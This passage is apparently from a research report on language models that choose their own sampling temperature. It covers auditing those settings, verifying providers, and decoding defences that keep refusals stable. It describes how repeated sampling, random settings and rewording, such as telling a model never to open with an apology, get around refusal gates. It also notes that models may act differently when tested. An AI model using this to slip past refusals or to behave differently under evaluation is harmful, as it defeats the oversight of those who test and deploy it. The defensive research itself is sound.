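A model can behave differently in tests and in real use without controlling its temperature. If its internal state distinguishes the two, that information can change its logits. This could have a larger effect than changing the temperature, because different logits can make compliance the most likely response, while temperature can't change which response ranks first. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* reports that in 2026 tests, frontier models could act at low target rates, usually with visible reasoning.

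Self-set decoding therefore adds little to a model's ability to evade oversight. It has more effect on what testers can assume. With ordinary decoding, they can test a model at a stated temperature and know that the deployed model uses the same one. A provider can also rule out nearly all random variation by fixing greedy decoding. Both assurances disappear if the model chooses its settings and nobody records them.

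### Recording and recomputing the settings

The simplest remedy is for the software to record the temperature and top-p at every token. At two bytes per number, a million tokens would need about 4 megabytes. The provider could then compare the settings at the start of refusals in its tests with those in real traffic, much as Beam's developers compared mentions of being tested. If the settings differed, the provider could repeat the tests with the values from real traffic.

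When the rule is deterministic, as in AutoDeco, an auditor with the weights should be able to recover the settings without a log. The auditor would feed the full text through the model and rerun the heads on the hidden state at each token. This is faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.

Small rounding differences could still matter near a cutoff. In the two-token example with top-p at 0.95, compliance becomes possible at a temperature of about 1.36. An error near that value could lead an auditor to conclude that a compliant answer was impossible when the model had a 5% chance of giving one. Logging the actual settings avoids this uncertainty.

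When the policy chooses temperatures at random, they can't be recovered from the weights and text alone, so the provider has to store the temperatures or the random choices that produced them. Zhou and colleagues already do this when they train Introspective LLM. For each token, they save whether the policy changed the temperature, the number it drew and the resulting temperature. A provider could save the same records when the model is in use.

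An exact replay also needs the random numbers that selected the tokens, and software that gives the same results each time, which ordinary serving software often doesn't. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of Qwen3-235B on the same input produced 80 different outputs. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a possible solution, in which the software checks tokens before releasing them to the user and rolls back if it finds a mismatch.

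### Checking that a provider runs what it declares

A provider's log helps an outsider only if the outsider trusts it, and there is some reason for caution. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that 11 of 31 commercial Llama services gave outputs that did not match the original weights. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reports a scan in which a reseller gave nearly identical answers under eight different Claude model names. The operator later confirmed that one model was behind all eight.

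#### Replay with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues developed a check called Token-DiFR, for which the verifier needs the model's weights, the sampling procedure and the seed. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the answer, recreates the random numbers, and works out which token the provider should have picked at each step. An honest provider's tokens match more than 98% of the time. When a token doesn't match, the verifier measures how far it fell short of the expected one, and averages this measure over many tokens.

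The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million tokens per configuration. Token-DiFR detected a version with weights compressed to 4 bits within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. It needed up to a few thousand tokens to detect that a provider used a temperature of 1.1 while claiming 1.0. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic version of Token-DiFR reliably detected this temperature change only when the trusted results came from matching hardware.

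A simulated bug is a closer comparison to a model that loosens its settings only briefly. At 1% of tokens, the sampler picked one of the two most likely tokens at random instead of sampling from the model's probabilities. The basic check could detect this for Llama 3.1 8B but not for Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed hardware. Scores that gave more weight to rare, large deviations worked better.

These experiments used fixed settings. To check AutoDeco, a verifier would also have to run the heads and apply their settings at each token, which should work in principle but hasn't been tested. If a policy chose temperatures at random, the verifier would also need a record of those draws. Many services don't provide what a replay needs. The survey of 205 models found 33 without temperature control and another 25 that did not accept a seed.

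#### Checks that need only text

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit that requires the text of the answers and the weights of the advertised model, but no seed. It fits one temperature to a whole batch of answers, then counts those that remain unusually surprising. On 26 services that appeared to be honest, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a different model secretly answered 10% of 200 requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

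API-TAIL fits a single temperature, so it can't show the settings at individual tokens. A model that used very different temperatures for different requests might look like a mixture of models. When deciding how much variation to accept, an auditor would probably need to include answers from the real model while it sets its own temperature.

#### Proofs for closed models

Neither check lets an outsider verify a model whose weights are secret. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes that the provider publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights, hidden instructions and sampling rule without revealing them. The provider then attaches to each answer a proof that anyone can check on an ordinary computer. Producing one proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

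The proof guarantees detection only above a threshold, and by default a provider could break the declared sampling rule for just under half of the tokens and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. Song designed these limits to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and excludes small changes to sampling. The method is therefore poorly suited to checking refusals, where a different setting at one opening token could change the whole answer.

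## What could keep refusals stable when the model sets its own randomness?

Logs and audits can show that a model loosened its sampling settings during a refusal, but only afterwards. To prevent a refusal from failing, a provider would have to override or limit those settings, or check the answer before the user sees it. Nobody appears to have tested these measures on a model that controls its own sampling, so the results below come from models run at fixed temperatures.

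### Refusal-gated decoding

The method that gives *Refusal-Gated Decoding* its title checks whether a model would refuse under greedy decoding before it allows any random sampling. It has four steps:

1. The model starts an answer with greedy decoding. This start is called the probe.
2. After each token, the software compares the probe with a list of known refusal openings. "I" matches because it could still become "I cannot", and "I cannot help" matches because it already contains a complete opening.
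3. If the probe stops matching, the software discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
4. If the probe matches until the answer ends or reaches the length limit, the user receives the greedy refusal.

For requests that the models didn't refuse, the probe used only 1.4 to 3.1 tokens on average. The software also reuses its computation for the prompt, so it doesn't process the prompt twice. The list of openings combines a standard set with 2 to 20 more for each model, which Howard and colleagues learned from separate requests. They kept an opening only if at least 98% of the responses that began with it were refusals.

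At temperature 2.0, the gate raised the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals in a single sample from 91.9% to 98.3%. It added 2.2 to 4.3% to the typical response time for requests the models didn't refuse, whereas generating a full greedy answer first would have nearly doubled it. At least 98.1% of these requests still received an ordinary high-temperature sample.

The remaining failures occur mostly because the gate doesn't recognise some refusals. It missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals. Many of the missed refusals began by stating the model's purpose or criticising the request. About a fifth of the samples for the requests behind them were not refusals, so the model lost 4.3% of its refusals overall.

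A variant of the method also runs a small classifier on the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt. If the classifier predicts with high confidence that the model won't refuse, the software skips the probe. If it predicts a refusal with high confidence, the software returns the greedy answer even when the wording isn't on the list. This variant added at most 0.5% to the response time, but for six of the seven models, Howard and colleagues computed the activations in advance and didn't count that time.

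Reading activations before sampling may also work for other kinds of model. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several passes. Its classifiers still worked without retraining when the researchers changed the answer length and the order in which the model filled in the text.

The gate preserves only refusals that the model would make under greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-7B refused 75.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests under greedy decoding, and the same share with the gate at temperature 2. The gate doesn't stop a jailbreak that makes the model comply under greedy decoding. It also preserves mistaken refusals, so models answered 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points fewer harmless requests than with ordinary sampling. An attacker might also get past the gate by telling the model never to begin with an apology, because the refusal could then fall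 outside the list. The variant that reads activations might resist this better, since it depends less on wording.

### Combining the gate with a temperature head

The gate should work with a learned temperature head. The software would ignore the head during the probe and use it only when sampling a new answer. Because AutoDeco leaves the language model's weights unchanged, the probe would show what the original model would do. The gate could then restore most of that model's refusals, whatever temperatures the heads would have chosen. A user's request for more variety could still change the greedy answer by changing the logits, but not by changing the sampling settings.

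Introspective LLM is a harder case because its training also changes the language model. If that training made the model comply with a request it had previously refused under greedy decoding, the gate would have no refusal to preserve. Developers would need to compare greedy refusals before and after training, and relearn the list of openings if the wording had changed.

Models that reason before answering raise another problem. Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off where a model offered it. With reasoning on, a probe at the start of the final answer would follow a long text that the model had sampled at temperatures it chose, and different samples of that text could lead to different greedy answers. Generating the reasoning greedily too would prevent this variation but remove much of the method's speed advantage.

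### What a temperature cap buys

A hard upper limit on temperature is simpler. In the two-token example, when refusal is the more likely token, the probability of compliance rises with temperature, so it is highest at the limit. The table shows this maximum probability for a logit gap of 4 and no top-p cutoff.

| Cap | One draw | Ten draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
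| 0.7 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 1.8% | 17% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 6.5% | 49% | 99.9% |

With temperature capped at 1.0, the chance of compliance cannot exceed 1.8% per draw, but an attacker who draws 100 times will probably get it at least once. A similar limit holds for a full vocabulary, because the chance of drawing anything other than the top-ranked token also rises with temperature. The cap is much weaker for borderline refusals, and with a gap of 1, the chance of compliance can reach 27%. If a jailbreak has already made compliance the top-ranked option, the cap gives no protection.

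Howard and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between a cap and their gate. The table shows the share of refused prompts that received at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples, averaged over the seven models.

| | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 23.2% | 11.4% |
| With gate | 5.4% | 4.5% |

Lowering the temperature from 2 to 1 halved the failures, while the gate removed about three quarters of them at temperature 2. With the gate, lowering the temperature made little further difference. A model that chose its own temperatures would often stay below a cap, so these figures only indicate what a cap might achieve.

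Limiting randomness may also slow attackers who learn from a model's answers. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) lowered temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and top-p from 0.95 to 0.5 on seven models and measured how much useful information each answer gave an attacker. It concludes that more varied output leaks more information, so an attack needs fewer queries.

Capping the temperature makes the model's outputs less varied. Introspective LLM already caps it at 1.5. Developers could lower the cap to 1.0, but the policy would lose the higher temperatures it uses on difficult problems. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much this would reduce accuracy.

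### Controlling the opening tokens

Since refusals seem most fragile at the start, a provider could fix the sampling settings there and let the model choose them afterwards. If the first four tokens were always chosen greedily, chance could not turn the opening of a refusal into a compliant one, however often the attacker tried. This needs no classifier or list of openings. But every story or solution to a given prompt would also begin with the same four tokens, and sampling could still depart from a refusal at the fifth.

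SafeDecoding goes further by changing the probabilities of the opening tokens. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, trained a second copy of the model, called the expert, on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. For the first two tokens, the decoder considers tokens that both models rank highly and calculates a new score for each:

$$P_{\text{new}} = P + \alpha\,(P_{\text{expert}} - P)$$

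Here *P* is the original model's probability and *α* is 3. Suppose a jailbreak has cut a refusal token's probability to 30%, but the expert still gives it 50%. The new score is 0.3 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.9. SafeDecoding can therefore make refusal rank first again, which changing the temperature cannot do.

SafeDecoding reduced the success rate of DeepInception, a jailbreak based on nested stories, from 100% to 0% on Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight model. The success rates of three other attacks fell from between 88% and 100% to at most 4%. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained no listed refusal phrase. This measure is unreliable, but GPT-4 also rated the responses much less harmful with SafeDecoding. The method increased generation time per token by 3% for Llama 2 and 7% for Vicuna.

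Controlling only the opening is not always enough, because the model can refuse and then comply, as it did in 31 of 250 responses. Attack success also rose when Xu and colleagues used a looser top-p cutoff, which let the decoder again draw harmful tokens that the method had made less likely. A temperature head could have the same effect, so a provider would need to fix the settings for these two tokens as well.

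The newer tests by Howard and colleagues show SafeDecoding's over-refusal more clearly. With Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 2, SafeDecoding refused 93.4% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests, compared with 75.7% for the gate. But it answered only 70.9% of the harmless ones, while the gate answered 91.9%. *LightDefense* (2025) tries to reduce over-refusal by adjusting the defence's strength to the model's uncertainty, and reports about 1% extra time per token.

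*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) proposes a cutoff based on safety instead of probability. The decoder removes every token whose estimated safety value is below a threshold and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Raising the temperature afterwards could not bring a removed token back. The paper proves a limit on how often the method intervenes unnecessarily, but the protection depends on accurate safety estimates. Estimates made from text sampled at one temperature could be wrong for a model that chose another.

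### Adding safety to the training reward

Developers could also train the temperature policy to protect refusals, by including harmful requests in the training data and rewarding the model for refusing them. This would add no delay when the model is in use. But if the model already refuses fairly reliably, the policy has little to learn from.

In the two-token example at temperature 1, there would be an 86% chance that all eight of Introspective LLM's attempts at a prompt refuse. They would then receive equal rewards, so every advantage would be zero and neither the temperature policy nor the language model would learn anything from that prompt. If one attempt complied, it would receive an advantage of about −2.6 and the others about +0.4. Training would therefore depend on rare failures, and developers would need more attempts per prompt or a large set of borderline requests. They could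 avoid this by calculating the probability of a compliant opening directly from the logits and penalising the policy for it.

The policy must also treat harmful requests differently from other prompts. TAMPO, by Dang and colleagues, can't do this because it uses one table of temperatures for all prompts, so rewarding refusals would also make answers to mathematics problems less varied.

Developers would also have to choose how to weigh safety against other goals. If they added safety to a combined reward like the one Bhardwaj and colleagues used for summaries, a high score for completeness could offset the penalty for a harmful answer. They would have to make the penalty large enough to prevent this, or give harmful answers no reward.

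### Checking the text

An output classifier evaluates the answer itself, so it doesn't need the sampling settings as input. Howard and colleagues describe one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, which scores the partial response at each token and can stop generation. Unlike the gate, it could catch harmful answers that the model would give under greedy decoding.

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful answers, independently each time. If the model complies on 1.8% of draws, a harmful answer would get through on 0.09% of them. Over 100 draws, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 84% to about 9%. The misses may not be independent, though, since a classifier that misses one answer may miss similar ones. The provider would also have to run another model, which will sometimes block harmless answers.

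The classifier's decision should not depend on random sampling either. When one model screens a request and answers it in the same generation, each new attempt also resamples the safety decision. *Depth, Not Breadth* therefore recommends a separate, deterministic check.

The measures differ most in whether they can stop a jailbreak that has already made compliance the most likely response:

| Measure | Can it stop such a jailbreak? | How repeated attempts could succeed | Main cost |
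|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal gate | No | Through refusals the gate misses | 2.2–4.3% longer response time |
| Temperature cap | No | Through any refusal, but more slowly | Less variety |
| Greedy opening | No | Through later tokens | Identical openings |
| SafeDecoding | Often | Through later tokens | A second model and more mistaken refusals |
| Safety reward | Only if training also changes the language model | Through any refusal, but more slowly | Harmful requests and reliable scoring in training |
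| Output classifier | Yes, if it recognises the answer | Through answers it misses | Another model and false alarms |

### Could unpredictable settings be a defence?

All these measures try to make behaviour more predictable. A moving-target defence instead keeps changing the system, so an attack designed for one configuration may fail on the next. If this worked for decoding settings, a policy that drew temperatures at random might itself be a safeguard.

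In *FlexLLM*, Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) built such a defence for developers who can reach a model only through an API. The researchers first tried harmful requests under different combinations of temperature, top-p, top-k and maximum length (3,990 combinations in the published algorithm) and gave each combination a weight. For every new request, the software draws a combination according to these weights and a system prompt from a pool of rephrased versions.

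They tested five older models with 7 billion parameters against four jailbreaks. These are the average attack success rates with one fixed setting, with purely random settings, and with the full defence:

| Model | Fixed | Random | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 50.5% | 49.0% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| Falcon | 10.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Guanaco | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

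Random settings alone did about as badly as fixed ones on every model except Falcon. Most of the benefit must therefore come from the choice of settings or from the system prompts. Chen and colleagues did not report attack success separately for each.

The paper has other weaknesses. Its most striking result, a fall in the attack's success rate from 74% to 0%, seems to compare the method with a different defence, since the same attack succeeded only 10% of the time with no defence. Chen and colleagues tuned and tested the method on requests from the same dataset, AdvBench. They also reported that two attacks adapted to the defence never succeeded, but they tested them on a model where the ordinary versions already failed every time without any defence.

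The published algorithm also appears to be reversed. It counts how often each combination produces "I'm sorry" in response to a harmful request, then makes the combinations with the most refusals less likely. If the software followed this rule, it would favour combinations under which the model complied. The measured improvement suggests that the software used a different rule or that the system prompts caused most of the improvement.

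Chen and colleagues report no test in which an attacker repeats a request, which is where random settings are most likely to fail. Suppose the software picks a temperature of 0.5 half the time and 1.5 otherwise. In the two-token example, the average chance of compliance is 3.3%, and an attacker who tries 100 times has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. At a fixed temperature of 0.5, 100 tries would have only a 3.3% chance of at least one success. The attacker doesn't need to know which temperature is in use, because enough attempts will include some at 1.5, where the model is more likely to comply.

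Changing the settings could still make a carefully tuned jailbreak less reliable. Xu and colleagues suggested randomising SafeDecoding's own parameters for this reason, but did not test the idea. Changing the settings could also keep them secret. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) showed that outsiders can recover hidden decoding settings through an API, and proposed replacing generated tokens at random with a probability of 0.1 to prevent this. The paper found little effect on fluency, but doing this at every token would alter at least one of the first four tokens of a refusal 34% of the time.
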